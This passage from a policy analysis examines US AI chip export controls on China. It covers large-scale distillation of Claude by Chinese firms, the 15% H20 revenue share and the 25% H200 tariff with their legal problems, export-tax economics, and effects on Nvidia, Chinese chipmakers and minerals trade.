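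CNAS argues that the 16 million exchanges contained a large amount of data. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute estimates the total at 150 to 400 billion tokens. CNAS says that a third of this would exceed by "orders of magnitude" the 6.4-billion-token dataset that DeepSeek used for one stage of training its R1 model. By these figures, a third is about 8 to 21 times as much, closer to one order of magnitude. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, compared with more than 13 million to MiniMax and 3.4 million to Moonshot. If DeepSeek's exchanges were of average length, they came to fewer than 4 billion tokens.

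Nobody knows how much the companies gained from distillation. To measure it, a researcher would have to train the same model with and without the distilled data, which could cost hundreds of millions of dollars and would require data the companies keep secret. CNAS notes that Chinese models do relatively well on coding and science tests and worse on abstract puzzles. This could result from distillation or from Chinese developers concentrating on useful skills.

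CNAS considers it unlikely that capable, competitive firms would invest in distillation if it were not worthwhile. But distillation costs so little that even a modest gain could justify it. At $15 per million tokens, Anthropic's 2025 list price for text generated by its mid-range model, 400 billion tokens would cost $6 million. The companies also seem unlikely to have saved much computing power by having the text generated in American data centres. If Claude used 100 billion weights per token, generating 400 billion tokens would take about 8 × 10²² operations, less than 1% of the European Union's training threshold. The companies would have gained mainly from the quality of the text, which reflects training they had not paid for.

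American developers have few legal means of stopping this. Their terms of service forbid customers from using outputs to train competing models, but a court order against a company in Shanghai is hard to enforce. Copyright offers little help because American courts do not grant it to works made by a machine alone. In Teece's terms, the invention is easy to copy and the law protects it poorly.

Distillation is also technically hard to detect, because a distiller can spread its requests over several providers. Amazon promises its cloud customers that it will not share their prompts or the model's answers with the model's developer, so Anthropic may not be able to see a distiller that reaches Claude through Amazon. Cloud companies also have less reason to look, since they earn money from the traffic and do not depend on any one model staying ahead. Chip export controls do not prevent this, because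 a Chinese company needs only an account to query the model.

### What a chip's price leaves out

A company buys a chip only if it expects to gain more than the price. Resale prices in China show part of that gain, since dealers there may charge up to twice the manufacturer's price. A company that would pay a dealer $60,000 for a chip gains at least $30,000 if it can buy the same chip under licence for $30,000. That gain is not part of Nvidia's sales, so a charge based on those sales, such as the government's 15% of H20 revenue, does not capture it.

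The price of a chip does not reflect the harm that a government fears from its use. A thousand H200s cost the same whether the buyer uses them to recommend videos or to develop cyberweapons, and the buyer has no reason to count the damage to others. If officials judged licence applications by their value, they would examine a large order from a shopping website and pass over a small one from a weapons laboratory.

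Blocked sales are also a poor measure of what a control costs the seller. The seller loses only the profit on those sales, and little of that if it can sell the same chips to someone else. Nvidia forecast $130 billion of revenue for the quarter to January 2027 while assuming no sales of data-centre computing products in China. The loss is greater when chips are plentiful, because no other buyer replaces the blocked customer.

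The effect of an export control depends on the buyer's next-best option. Suppose a chip that sells for $30,000 is worth $60,000 to a Chinese developer. If the developer can rent an equivalent chip abroad for $35,000 over the chip's lifetime, a ban on sales costs it only $5,000, even though the exporter loses a $30,000 sale. If it has no substitute, the ban costs it the full $30,000 it would have gained. The Dutch ban on selling EUV machines to China is close to the second case. ASML loses roughly $200 million in revenue on each machine it doesn't sell, but China has no other source, and one machine can process enough wafers for tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips a year.

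## Fees, tariffs and other ways for the state to take a share

A government that lets a company sell chips abroad can also ask for part of the money. For sales to China, the United States asked for 15% of the revenue from Nvidia's H20 in August 2025 and put a 25% tariff on the H200 in January 2026. Neither measure seems to have raised much. Nvidia's sales figures suggest that the government had collected less than $1 billion by late October 2026. By comparison, Nvidia (2026) recorded $11.8 billion of ordinary income tax for the three months to July alone.

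### The 15% arrangement

President Trump announced the H20 arrangement and said he had first asked for 20%. NPR's *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15%* (2025) said it was unclear which executive power he had used, or whether the payment was a tax. AMD reportedly accepted the same terms for its MI308 chip. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the deal as a model for other companies wanting to sell sensitive technology to China, according to Fortune (2025).

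No regulation followed. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, told investors later that month that officials had expressed only an "expectation" of receiving 15%. Some Chinese customers already had licences, but Nvidia had not shipped anything under them. Kress said Nvidia did not have to pay until it saw "a true regulatory document", according to TechRepublic's *Nvidia Awaits Rules on US Plan to Take 15% of China Sales*.

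Nvidia's *Form 10-K* (2026) puts H20 sales under these licences at about $60 million, which would make the government's 15% share about $9 million. Neither Nvidia nor the government appears to have reported a payment. Expectations had been much higher. HotHardware's *NVIDIA H200 AI Chip Exports To China Finally Approved* cites an estimate that Nvidia could have sold China about $23 billion of chips in 2025 without the export ban, which would have given the government about $3.5 billion.

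### Why the government could not simply charge a fee

The Constitution forbids export taxes: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The government may charge exporters for a service only if the charge matches the service. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbour tax of 0.125% on the value of exported cargo, because the value of cargo is a poor measure of how much a ship uses a port. A charge of 15% of a chip's price is even less related to what BIS spends on reviewing a licence.

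The H20 gave the government a possible way around this, because a chip shipped directly from TSMC's factory in Taiwan to China is arguably never exported "from any State".

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 bars BIS from charging a fee in connection with submitting, processing or considering a licence application, wherever the chip comes from. The government could argue that a share of later sales is not a fee for the application, or that Nvidia offered the money voluntarily. But if a company can get its licence only by agreeing to pay, the payment is hard to separate from the application.

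A court may never settle the question, because the companies best placed to sue need BIS's approval for their next sale. Nvidia warned investors that a request for a share of its revenue "may subject us to litigation" and help competitors without such an arrangement.

### The tariff on the H200

The administration used an import tariff to claim a share of H200 sales to China. Trump announced in December 2025 that the government would receive 25% of these sales. A proclamation of 14 January 2026 then imposed a 25% tariff on the chips under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security.

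The licence terms require H200s bound for China to be tested in the United States, so the chips enter the country, incur the tariff and leave again. HotHardware's *Trump Outlines 25% Tariff On Advanced AMD And NVIDIA AI Chips* points out that this turns an import tariff into a levy on exports.

The tariff covers very few other chips. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026) gives its two technical ranges:

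| TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Chip in this range |
|---|---|---|
| 14,000 to 17,500 | 4,500 to 5,000 | Nvidia H200 |
| 20,800 to 21,100 | 5,800 to 6,200 | AMD MI325X |

The H20 is too slow for either range and the B200 is too fast. The proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), also exempts chips for American data centres, repairs, research, start-ups, consumer products, civil industry and the public sector, and lets the Commerce Secretary add other uses. According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* (2026), the data-centre exemption is for sites with more than 100 megawatts of new AI load. The owner of a small data centre might therefore have to pay the tariff unless another exemption applied.

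Importers who re-export goods can usually claim back most of the duty, a refund known as drawback. The proclamation excludes drawback. Without that exclusion, the tariff would have raised almost nothing from chips bound for China.

### What the tariff has raised

Nvidia does not publish how much tariff it has paid on the H200, but its sales give a rough upper limit. In the three months to July 2026, shipments of Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H20 and H200) to China were less than 1% of its $89 billion data-centre revenue, so under $890 million. They rose to $2.4 billion in the next three months, about 2% of total revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. If every chip had been an H200 and the tariff had applied to the full sale price, the government would have collected at most about $820 million over the six months.

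The true figure could be much lower. Financial Express's *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that the $2.4 billion covers all licensed Hopper products and that Nvidia did not say how much came from the H200. Eastland had described the same sum as sales of less advanced chips. Customs duty also normally depends on the price the importer paid, which may be closer to Nvidia's cost than to what a Chinese customer pays. If a $30,000 chip enters the country at a declared value of $7,600, the duty is $1,900, or about 6% of the sale price. That would lower the upper limit to about $200 million.

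A Reuters report from November is hard to reconcile with these figures. It said about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's permission to enter mainland China, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. At $30,000 each, they would be worth $18 billion, more than five times the most Nvidia could have earned from licensed Hopper sales over the two quarters. If they all passed through American customs, the government has collected far more than the estimates above. But Nvidia said in August that it had made only "a fraction of the allowed shipments".

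### Legal doubts about the tariff

A challenge to the tariff would be harder to win than a challenge to the 15% arrangement. In *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976), a case about imported oil, the Supreme Court held that Section 232 lets the president charge money on imports as well as limit their quantity. Courts also tend to defer to presidents on national security.

The tariff fits its stated purpose poorly. The proclamation says that the United States fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs and depends too much on foreign suppliers. But the tariff exempts most domestic uses and falls mainly on chips that leave the country. Cassidy Levy Kent observed that if the tariff was meant to carry out Trump's 25% promise, it would be "a novel use of Section 232 authority".

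The ban on export taxes could also apply. In *Turpin v. Burgess* (1886), the Supreme Court said it covers duties charged because goods are exported or intended for export, and a tariff with these exemptions comes close to such a duty. By sending the chips through the United States, the administration also gave up the argument that they are never exported from a state.

It is also unclear why exporters could not test the chips in a foreign trade zone, where goods can normally stay and leave again without incurring duty. The proclamation imposes the tariff on goods in these zones when they enter the country for consumption. But Nvidia says that any H200 shipped under the programme is subject to the tariff. It is unlikely to test the point in court, since it praised the arrangement as "a thoughtful balance that is great for America" (Buchwald and Eadicicco, 2026, *Trump enacts 25% tariff on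 chips*).

### When an export tax raises national income

In economic theory, a country can gain by taxing an export if foreign buyers have few alternatives. Suppose Chinese demand for a chip is P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q the number sold, and each chip costs 20 to make. If many American firms compete, they push the price down to 20 and sell 80 chips at no profit. A tax of 40 per chip raises the price to 60 and reduces sales to 40. The government collects 1,600, all of it from foreign buyers.

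The tax that raises the most revenue equals 1/ε of the price buyers pay, where ε is the percentage fall in sales when the price rises by 1%. At a price of 60, ε is 1.5, so this tax is two-thirds of 60, or 40.

A monopolist doesn't need the tax to get this result. Its profit, (P − 20) × Q, is highest when it sells 40 chips at 60, and it earns the same 1,600. Nvidia has competitors, but its gross margin of about 75% suggests that it already charges far more than its costs. Taxing such a firm can't add much to national income, although it does change who receives it. With a 25% charge on revenue, the firm chooses Q to maximise 0.75 × P × Q − 20 × Q:

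| | No charge | 25% of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | 40 | 36.7 |
| Price | 60 | 63.3 |
| Firm's profit | 1,600 | 1,008 |
| Government revenue | 0 | 581 |
| National total | 1,600 | 1,589 |

The firm loses 592, of which 581 goes to the government. The remaining 11 is lost because the firm now sells fewer chips than would earn the most for the country. A profit tax of about 36% would raise the same 581 without this loss, because the firm would have no reason to change its price.

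The size of the loss depends on the cost of a chip. Nvidia said in August 2026 that it was short of supply. If it could instead use the same factory capacity to make a chip worth 60 to an American customer, the real cost of exporting a chip would be 60. The firm would then export 20 chips without the charge and 10 with it, and the country's gain from exporting would fall by a quarter, from 400 to 300.

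If the chips are already in a warehouse and nobody else wants them, selling them costs close to nothing, and a levy on revenue does not change the seller's most profitable price. This may help explain why Nvidia, by its own account, has been unable to pass any of the H200 tariff on to customers. Before its first licensed shipments, it had taken a $0.4 billion charge for excess H200 stock and purchase commitments. Its customers could also turn to Huawei or rent chips abroad.

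Competition between American exporters strengthens the case for a tax. If two equally strong American firms each decided how many chips to sell, they would sell about 53 between them and earn 1,422. A tax of 20 per chip would bring sales back to 40 and the national total, including tax revenue, back to 1,600. A foreign competitor such as Huawei makes the case less clear. Brander and Spencer (1985) showed that a government may do better to subsidise exports when a home firm and a foreign rival compete on quantity, because the subsidy helps the home firm win market share. Eaton and Grossman (1986) found that a tax is usually better when the firms compete on price.

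### Adding the cost to security

Suppose each chip sold to China also does some harm to American security. The table shows the national total in the one-firm example after subtracting that harm. The fourth column shows the highest total the government could get by choosing how many chips the firm may sell.

| Harm per chip | No control | 25% of revenue | Best charge or quota | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
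| 0 | 1,600 | 1,589 | 1,600 (40 chips) | 0 |
| 20 | 800 | 856 | 900 (30 chips) | 0 |
| 60 | −800 | −611 | 100 (10 chips) | 0 |
| 90 | −2,000 | −1,711 | 0 (no chips) | 0 |

The government can reach the best result by charging the firm an amount per chip equal to the harm that chip causes, or by setting a quota. If each chip causes a harm of 20, for example, a charge of 20 and a quota of 30 chips lead to the same sales. The charge gives the government 600 and leaves the firm with 900, while if the government gives the quota away, the firm keeps all 1,500. The government could auction the quota instead, but that would raise the same legal problems as a licence fee.

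Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) explains how to choose between a charge and a quota when officials are unsure of the costs and benefits. Suppose demand is higher than they expected, at P = 120 − Q. With the charge of 20, the firm sells 40 chips and the national total is 1,600. With the quota, it still sells 30 and the total is 1,500. But if the buyer could build a cluster that does an extra 500 of harm once it has more than 35 chips, the total under the charge falls to 1,100, below the quota's 1,500.

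A charge is better than a quota when each extra chip does about the same harm, but a quota is better when harm rises steeply beyond some number. Training the largest models requires big clusters, which is a reason to prefer a quota. But the quota should depend on what the buyer could do with the chips. The current 50% cap depends on Nvidia's American sales, so it rises when those sales rise, whether or not the risk from China has changed.

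A ban is best if a chip does more harm than the most any buyer would pay above its cost. In this example, that amount is 80. A ban may also be best at lower levels of harm if officials can't tell dangerous buyers from harmless ones. The dangerous buyers may be willing to pay more, so a charge alone could drive away the harmless ones first. American policy on the H200 combines a review of each buyer with a quota and a charge.

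### Does a charge put a price on national security?

Critics object that a chip too dangerous to sell to China is still too dangerous when the government gets a share. John Moolenaar warned in August 2025 that the H20 arrangement would give the government an incentive to grant licences. That incentive could become large. If the companies shipped all of the nearly 880,000 chips that BIS had approved by May 2026, at $30,000 each, a 25% share would be about $6.6 billion, or 28 times BIS's annual budget. The money would go to the Treasury, not BIS, but the president oversees both.

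The rates also do not seem to reflect any estimate of harm. In the example above, a 25% charge leads to the right number of sales only if the harm is about a tenth of the price. The government has not published a figure for the harm, and Trump's account of settling for 15% after asking for 20% sounds like bargaining.

Defenders can reply that if the government would allow a sale anyway, the public may as well receive part of the profit. This argument supports the H20 charge better than the H200 tariff. Officials announced in July 2025 that H20 sales would resume, before anyone mentioned the 15% charge. Trump announced the H200 approval and the 25% tariff together, so nobody can tell whether he would have approved the sales without the money.

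A charge could also give the government leverage, because it can offer to lower the rate in a negotiation. That gives it some leverage over Nvidia but little over China as long as Nvidia pays the whole tariff, since a lower rate would not save Chinese buyers anything. Chinese buyers want the chips, so the government's leverage over them comes from its control over export licences.

### Shares, subsidies and investment pledges

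The US government can also take a share of a chip company's profits by owning stock instead of charging for exports. In August 2025 it acquired 9.9% of Intel, buying 433.3 million new shares at $20.47 each, or $8.9 billion. It paid with grants that it had already awarded to Intel but not yet handed over. Each $10 rise in Intel's share price adds about $4.3 billion to the value of the stake, but the government could also lose money, which it cannot do with a tariff. It gained little formal control over the company because it has no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

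The grants originally came with a different form of profit-sharing. Under the 2022 CHIPS Act programme, a company that received more than $150 million had to share part of any cash flow that exceeded its own forecast by an agreed margin, up to 75% of the grant. A company could reduce the chance of paying by forecasting high cash flow, but a high forecast would make it harder to justify the subsidy. When the government took its Intel shares, it gave up profit-sharing on the $2.2 billion that Intel had already received.

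Investment pledges bring the government no direct payment. In August 2025 Trump threatened a 100% tariff on chips but promised to exempt companies that had committed to building in the United States. The January 2026 proclamation plans broader tariffs, with lower rates for companies that invest in American chip production. Jacobs reports in *The US formalizes 25% tariff on Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X chips* that Nvidia pledged to spend $500 billion over four years and that TSMC's planned investment in Arizona exceeds $165 billion.

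Such figures are hard to compare. In April 2025, Nvidia announced plans to produce up to $500 billion worth of AI infrastructure in the United States with its partners, which is the value of the output rather than money invested. Companies may also pledge spending they had already planned. A tariff exemption takes effect at once, while a factory takes years to build, so the government needs a way to withdraw the exemption if construction stops.

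Investment pledges and shares have an advantage over export charges because they don't depend on selling more to China. Corporate tax, which gives the federal government up to 21% of a company's taxable profit, mostly doesn't depend on it either. Licensed Hopper sales to China made up only about 2% of Nvidia's revenue even in their best quarter, so a government that relies on corporate tax would gain little revenue from approving a risky sale.

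## Effects on chip companies and on China's own industry

Officials and companies disagree far more about how chip sales to China affect the American and Chinese chip industries than about the money Washington could collect on those sales.

### Dependence or denial

Supporters of selling AI chips to China, of whom Nvidia's Jensen Huang is the best known, want to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Developers who use Nvidia chips write programs for CUDA, and each program makes it harder to switch later. Huawei then has fewer customers to pay for its next chip and fewer programmers to find faults in its software, while Nvidia has more money for research. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said in July 2025 that he wanted to sell Chinese developers enough to get them "addicted" to American technology.

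A ban could also help Huawei directly, because it gives China's best AI engineers a reason to work on Huawei's problems. *China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge* (Chan, 2026) describes how the controls pushed Chinese labs to work with Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, on making chips and software fit together. Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, thinks the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up China's chip development later.

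Opponents of selling chips to China answer that Beijing intends to replace American chips anyway, so sales only give Chinese companies more computing power in the meantime. Feith told senators that China had built up high-speed rail, solar panels, batteries, electric vehicles and drones without facing comparable American controls. He also thinks market share in China is the wrong measure, because Chinese cloud companies could use the chips to train better models and compete with American companies in other countries. China's dependence on American chips is also hard to use as leverage, because chips keep working after Washington stops selling new ones, and buyers who expect a ban can stockpile, as Chinese firms did with high-bandwidth memory in 2024.

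Both sides could be partly right, since a ban can speed up Huawei's progress and still leave China with less computing power for years. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, gives a rough idea of what is at stake. It estimates how many times more computing power the United States would have in 2030 than all Chinese firms together, including what they rent abroad:

| American policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows fast |
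|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms may rent from large US cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls on renting and smuggling, and no H200 licences | 17 times | 5 times |

If supporters of selling chips to China are completely right, open access would keep Chinese production growing slowly and strict controls would make it grow fast. In that case, the American lead in 2030 would be about fivefold under either policy. Strict controls would give a bigger lead before then, about twelvefold in 2027, but leave China with a stronger chip industry afterwards. These are scenarios, and the 2030 figures depend heavily on how fast Chinese factories can expand.

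### What American suppliers have lost

Nvidia's revenue from China and Hong Kong was about $17 billion in the year to January 2025, or 13% of its total. When the US government restricted the H20 chip that April, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments, somewhat less than it had warned, and could not ship another $2.5 billion of orders that quarter. In August 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year, so Nvidia might have sold considerably more there than it did.

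Nvidia still reported revenue 103% higher in the quarter to October 2026 than a year earlier. At that quarter's pace, it takes in $17 billion of revenue in about two weeks. The investment bank Jefferies predicted that the November 2026 rule on rented chips would cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, said the rule would not affect total revenue because other customers were waiting for the chips. She is probably right as long as the shortage lasts. Mathur's *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (2026) notes that Kress gave no reason for ending the licensed sales to China.

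Nvidia's research shows little sign of harm from the lost sales. The company's operating expenses, which include research, rose 57% in a year to $9.2 billion in the October quarter. That quarter it also paid shareholders $28.1 billion in dividends and share repurchases. With that much spare cash, Nvidia can afford any research it considers worthwhile, so most of the profit from extra sales in China would probably go to shareholders.

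Most suppliers are in a weaker position. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), a New York Fed staff study by Crosignani, Han and colleagues, compared American companies whose Chinese customers had been put under US export controls with other American companies. Around the announcement of the controls, the affected suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5% relative to what overall market movements would predict, a loss of $857 million for the average company and $130 billion in total. Their profits, employment and bank borrowing fell afterwards. They also became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, even ones that the controls did not cover, and the study found no evidence that they replaced these customers with others at home or in friendly countries.

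The $130 billion reflects the losses investors expected within days of each announcement, which may differ from what the companies eventually lost. The results also come mainly from before the AI boom, when suppliers did not have other buyers waiting. But they show the effect on an ordinary supplier better than Nvidia's accounts do.

Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking machines, warned in November 2022 that the new rules could cost it up to $2.5 billion in the following year. But its sales to China held steady at about $7.3 billion and then rose to about $10.1 billion in 2024, because Chinese factories bought so many machines that were still legal. Some of those purchases were stockpiling, which replaces sales the company would otherwise make later. American toolmakers are easier to replace than Nvidia. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* attributes 41% of the value added in chipmaking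 equipment to the United States and 24% each to Europe and Japan, and warns that foreign companies can take over sales when American rules are stricter than allies' rules.

Forecasts for a complete break with China are much gloomier. Boston Consulting Group estimated in 2020 that American companies would lose 18 percentage points of world market share and 37% of their revenue if all chip sales to China were banned. In 2025 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, estimated that a complete break would reduce sales by about $77 billion and research spending by nearly a quarter in the first year. The actual controls don't cover most ordinary chips, so they haven't tested either forecast. The research estimate depends on how closely research budgets follow sales, and Nvidia's budget has clearly not depended on sales to China.

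### How much began before October 2022

China has been trying to build its own chip industry for decades. Chan traces the effort through the founding of Hua Hong in the 1990s and SMIC in 2000 to a 2014 plan for China to become a leader in every major part of the industry by 2030. The state's main chip investment fund, known as the Big Fund, raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, so about half of the total came before the American chip controls and half after. In September 2022, a month before the controls, the government issued a confidential order for state companies to replace foreign software by 2027, the Wall Street Journal later reported.

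Some of this early effort was a reaction to American policy. Chan says the first Trump administration sped up the programme by cutting Huawei off from TSMC and helping to stop the sale of EUV machines, and that the Biden administration's controls of 2022 and 2023 also sped it up. October 2022 is therefore a poor dividing line between what China would have done anyway and what it did in response.

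Eight years of subsidies had not displaced Nvidia, which still had at least 90% of the Chinese AI chip market before 2023. In 2025 domestic chips had 41%, according to figures from the market research firm IDC that Chan cites, and Huawei made about half of these. The change in market share alone can't show that the controls helped Chinese chipmakers. If Nvidia sold 90 chips and Chinese companies sold 10, a rule that cut Nvidia's sales to 14 would raise the Chinese share to about 42% even if Chinese companies still sold only 10.

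Chinese output also grew. Besides Huawei's production, Chan cites Cambricon's plan to deliver 500,000 AI chips in 2026. SMIC has begun testing a Chinese immersion lithography machine. Reuters has reported a working prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen, though Chan thinks commercial use is probably years away. China's latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome the American controls.

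Chan and Feith agree that Beijing wanted its own chips long before 2022, but disagree about whether the controls made success more likely. Feith argues that easing the controls would "subsidize" China's industry, because they deny it time, tools and know-how. This argument is convincing for chipmaking machines, which a Chinese factory can use to make Huawei's chips, but less so for finished Nvidia chips, which compete with Huawei's for the same customers.

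### Beijing's limits on buying Nvidia chips

The dependence strategy works only if Beijing lets its companies buy the chips. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about the H20 in July 2025 and then discouraged companies from buying it. The Financial Times reported that Lutnick's "addicted" remark had insulted senior officials. In September, regulators told companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip that Nvidia had made for China. In November, according to Reuters, the government ordered state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and sites less than 30% complete had to remove foreign ones.

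Beijing was more flexible about the H200. In August 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that it had begun to approve deliveries individually. The American licences were understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but Beijing required companies to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that American records list the nearly 880,000 licensed Nvidia and AMD chips as "Approved, not shipped", but those records stop in May.

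Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could use Nvidia's H200 for training but should prefer Chinese chips for inference. This makes sense if the government wants to replace Nvidia gradually. Huawei's chips are weakest at training, so banning the H200 for that use would hurt Chinese AI developers most. Inference gives Chinese chipmakers a large market that they can already serve.

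Chinese companies still want Nvidia's products. A server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan, or about $900,000, by the end of October, according to a person familiar with the market cited by CNA. That was about three times the price a year earlier, and more than three times the roughly $250,000 that the Supermicro case implies for an eight-chip server. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, less powerful chips that comply with the American rules, with a combined list price above $35 billion. Companies would be unlikely to pay such prices or place such large orders if Chinese chips were a close substitute.

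### Minerals and other countermeasures

China has retaliated mainly by restricting mineral exports. It refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets for electric motors, weapons and chipmaking machines. It also dominates the supply of some other metals that chipmakers need. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) cites US Geological Survey estimates that China produced 99% of the world's raw gallium in 2025, about 80% of its natural graphite and 36% of its mined antimony.

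| Introduced | Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Export licences for gallium and germanium | In force |
| December 2024 | No exports to US military users or for military purposes | In force |
| December 2024 | No exports to the United States, in principle, of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials; stricter checks on graphite | Suspended through 27 January 2027 |
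| April 2025 | Export licences for seven rare earths | In force |
| October 2025 | Licences for more rare earths, and for some foreign goods made with Chinese ones | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

Beijing tied these measures closely to chips. It announced the December 2024 ban the day after BIS imposed export controls on high-bandwidth memory. The October 2025 measures imitated the foreign direct product rule. A company outside China would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. Beijing would have reviewed exports for making advanced chips case by case.

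Those measures came ten days after BIS published the Affiliates Rule. After the two presidents met in South Korea at the end of October 2025, each government suspended its new restrictions for a year. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology controls and China kept exporting minerals. American officials still complained that rare-earth magnets were arriving too slowly, and Beijing said the November 2026 rule on rented chips broke the two leaders' understanding.

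On 17 November Beijing threatened unspecified countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. A week later it extended the suspension of its December 2024 ban on critical mineral exports by only two months. General licensing requirements remained, Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington research group, told VOA (*China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026). Xinhua likewise describes the step as suspending one clause of the 2024 announcement. The short extension lets Beijing bring the ban back soon after the wider trade truce ends on 10 January if talks go badly.

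Chips may still be open to negotiation. Neither Trump's opening remarks nor China's account of the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen mentioned them, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. But Trump told Fox News that week that the United States might sell China Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

Mineral controls have the same weakness as chip controls, because they give buyers a reason to find another supplier. Washington is already urging allies to develop other sources. But new mines and refineries take years to build, and private investors risk China lifting its restrictions and pushing prices down again. Nvidia's potential Chinese competitors face a similar risk if Washington suddenly allows sales of better chips, so unpredictable American sales could slow them.

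China has also acted directly against American companies. In 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's products, and in 2025 its competition regulator said Nvidia had broken antitrust law in connection with an earlier acquisition. Suppliers' losses from export controls therefore include the cost of retaliation as well as the value of blocked exports.

### Competition among the remaining buyers

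If chips are scarce, every chip that goes to China could have gone to someone else. Senator Jim Banks's GAIN AI Act, which the Senate put into its version of the 2025 defence bill, would have given American buyers priority. Before exporting an advanced chip to a country under a US arms embargo, a company would have had to certify that American customers had been able to buy the chip first, that the company had no backlog of American orders, and that the foreign buyer was not getting better terms than American buyers. Microsoft and Amazon supported the proposal, Nvidia opposed it, and Congress left it out of the final bill. The licence terms of January 2026 revived part of it by requiring that exports to China not delay American orders.

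The condition on backlogs might have turned a rule about priority into a ban. Kress says that Nvidia has more orders than it can fill, so it might never have been able to make the certification. If the shortage ended, the condition would have had no effect, since American customers could have bought all the chips they wanted. The bill would also have transferred money from Nvidia to its American customers. A Chinese company willing to pay $60,000 for a chip could no longer have outbid an American company willing to pay $40,000, so Nvidia would have had less reason to raise its price.

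Giving American buyers priority would still let Nvidia serve its largest American customers first. Start-ups and universities would have little protection unless regulators also supervised how Nvidia divided its supply.

Controls on third countries favour large cloud companies more directly, because the November 2026 rule exempts American companies from licences that their local competitors in Malaysia need. Even where the rules are the same, lawyers and customer checks cost a small company more relative to its size. If compliance costs $1 million a year, that adds 3% to the cost of 1,000 chips at $30,000 each but only 0.03% to the cost of 100,000. If Chinese firms rented from US cloud companies, as in Rhodium's scenario, the largest of those companies would get still more business.

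This could eventually hurt Nvidia, because the biggest cloud companies are also designing chips to replace Nvidia's. Tom's Hardware reported that sales to the big companies rose 23% from the July quarter to the October quarter, while sales to smaller cloud companies and other businesses rose 18%. Both figures predate the November rule, so they can be used as a baseline for judging its effect.

Smaller countries' access to chips depends on Nvidia's caution as well as on the law. Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures' in the face of new AI GPU rental* reports that Nvidia cut off about half of its Asian buyers in July 2026, four months before BIS required licences for four Southeast Asian countries. Crosignani and colleagues found that suppliers also dropped Chinese customers whom the controls did not cover. A supplier may find it cheaper to refuse a small customer's order than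 to prove it is safe. A Thai company with no Chinese connection can lose its supply this way, and it has no licence decision to appeal.

### What would separate the two theories

A clean test would need several years in which Washington allowed sales, Beijing allowed purchases and Chinese companies chose for themselves. There has been no such period since 2022, but narrower observations provide some evidence.

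| Observation | If sales keep China dependent | If Beijing will replace the chips anyway | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing's response when Washington allows a chip | Lets companies buy freely | Limits purchases | It limited the H20 and H200 |
| What Chinese companies buy when they can choose | Mostly Nvidia | More Chinese chips as these improve | Strong demand for Nvidia chips, even at very high prices |
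| Chinese chipmakers' growth while Nvidia is selling | Slows | Continues | Huawei kept expanding in 2024, when H20 sales were high |
| Investment in Chinese chips after a new American control | Rises sharply | Changes little | SMIC's shares rose by as much as 9% after the November 2026 rule |

The first and third results favour denial. Nvidia's revenue from China rose by about two-thirds in the year to January 2025, and Huawei stockpiled processor dies and memory for its own chips over the same period. Beijing then turned down much of what Washington offered. Supporters of selling can reply that, after several years of American controls, Beijing no longer trusted the supply. If so, its refusals show that the dependence strategy is hard to revive, but not that it would have failed without the controls.

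The second and fourth results give more support to those who favor selling. Chinese companies depend on Nvidia, and investors expected the latest control to help SMIC. They also expected it to hurt Chinese AI developers, and shares in MiniMax and Z.AI fell by as much as 6.5% and 6.8% on the same day. A day's share prices show only what investors expect. SMIC's spending on new factories over the next few years will be better evidence of the control's effect.

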